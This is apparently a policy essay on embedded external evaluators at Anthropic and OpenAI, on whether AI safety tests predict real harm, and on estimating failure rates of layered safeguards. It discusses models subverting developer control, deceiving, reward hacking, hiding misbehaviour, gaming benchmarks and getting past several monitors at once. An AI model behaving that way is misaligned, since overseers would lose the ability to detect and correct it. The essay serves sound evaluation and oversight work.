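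One early result shows what access to private figures can add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put its central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers who took it to mean that the company was well short of doubling its research speed were mistaken, and only someone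 with the private figures could correct them.

Readers must now trust METR instead, because Anthropic redacted much of its evidence on the speedup. A parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions, and White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to share the full report. White wrote that the redacted information could speed up other developers, but accepted that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

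OpenAI's agreements, signed in November, bear more directly on whether its tests work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's plan for METR to search its largest reinforcement learning run for misbehavior, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Such a search could show roughly how much the tests overlook. Suppose OpenAI's own tests found 40 failures, METR's separate search found 30, and 20 were on both lists. If the two searches were independent,

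estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

and OpenAI's tests found about two-thirds of the failures. If some failures are hard for everyone to see, the true total is higher and the tests are worse than this suggests.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four subjects of study, including whether evaluations can get models to subvert their developers' control and whether models do so when OpenAI's staff use them. Studying both lets Apollo compare the models' behavior in tests directly with their behavior in use. If the tests provoke no subversion but records of internal use contain some, the tests have missed it.

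*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). OpenAI is not paying for the work, but it must approve the staff and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it may tell the public if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

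Critics doubt that these arrangements go far enough. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not delivered the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR discloses such ties. These criticisms are good reasons not to treat an assessor's presence as a certification. An insurer that charged a developer less just because METR had an office there would be relying on METR's reputation when it needs METR's findings.

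GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Together, these proposals would come close to a scored forecast, provided the claims were precise enough to be proven wrong. A developer would need to claim, for example, that its monitors catch at least 95% of attempts to delete data without permission, rather than that they are "robust".

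### How far the fund comparison holds

Credit ratings suggest that a grade can predict well. Investors rely heavily on fund ratings even though these predict only weakly. AI tests have some advantages over fund ratings. New money and competition tend to erase a fund's lead over its rivals, but a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, stay the same however many people use it. If everything else also stays the same, a harm rate measured on a large enough sample should persist almost completely. Only about 28% of the gap between top- and bottom-rated funds survived ten years, so that figure isn't a suitable estimate of how well an AI score will persist.

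AI evaluators could also find out much faster than investors whether their scores predict anything. Suppose a fund manager truly beats the market by one percentage point a year, and luck moves the fund's yearly result by about five points either way. Distinguishing the manager's skill from luck with the usual confidence would take around 100 years of returns. But telling a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 conversations with each system, which a large bank might have in a few weeks. For common harms, the main obstacle is that few companies count them and publish the results.

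In other ways, predicting from AI safety tests is harder than predicting from fund ratings. A fund's star rating summarizes returns, which investors also want to predict, while most safety tests measure stand-ins for harm. A model's fixed weights help with prediction only until the developer replaces the model. Unlike funds, models also face attackers. An unlucky fund may recover by chance, but once someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, more people will use it until the developer fixes the problem.

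### Harms too rare to count

Nobody can score forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened, so a critic could object that requiring predictive validity is useless for the harms that matter most, since a regulator can't wait for engineered pandemics to occur to learn which tests predict them.

Developers can at least check their tests against milder events. A model that might one day escape its developer's control would probably try smaller things first, such as getting around an access limit or hiding what it did, and these already happen often enough for developers to count them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that some of them happen long before release. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem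 arose much earlier in development. A useful record of these events would therefore have to cover training and internal use as well as customers' conversations.

The link between small events and a catastrophe is still an assumption. A decline in recorded misbehavior could mean that models have become safer or that they have become better at hiding it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether developers have merely trained their models to do well on the alignment benchmarks they report. The risk is difficult to bound with confidence, even over a few months.

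Engineers in other fields estimate the chance of disasters they have never seen by measuring how often each safeguard fails and combining the results. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards, each of which misses 1% of a model's attempts to do something forbidden. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same attempt is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

But a model clever enough to get past one safeguard may well get past the others. If an attempt that beats the first has a 50% chance against each of the other two, the result is

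0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 in 400

which is 2,500 times higher. Testing the safeguards one at a time would produce the same 1% figures in both cases if the company measured each against a fresh set of attempts. It has to test them together, against people or models that are trying to beat all three.

These tests can show that a safeguard is weak and support modest claims about the attacks the testers tried, but they can't give a regulator a calibrated probability of catastrophe. A decision to permit a model that could cause a catastrophe therefore has to rest partly on limits that don't depend on the model's good behavior, such as which computers it can reach and who can shut it down. Inspectors can check those limits directly, but the limits, like the tests, need rechecking whenever the model becomes more capable.
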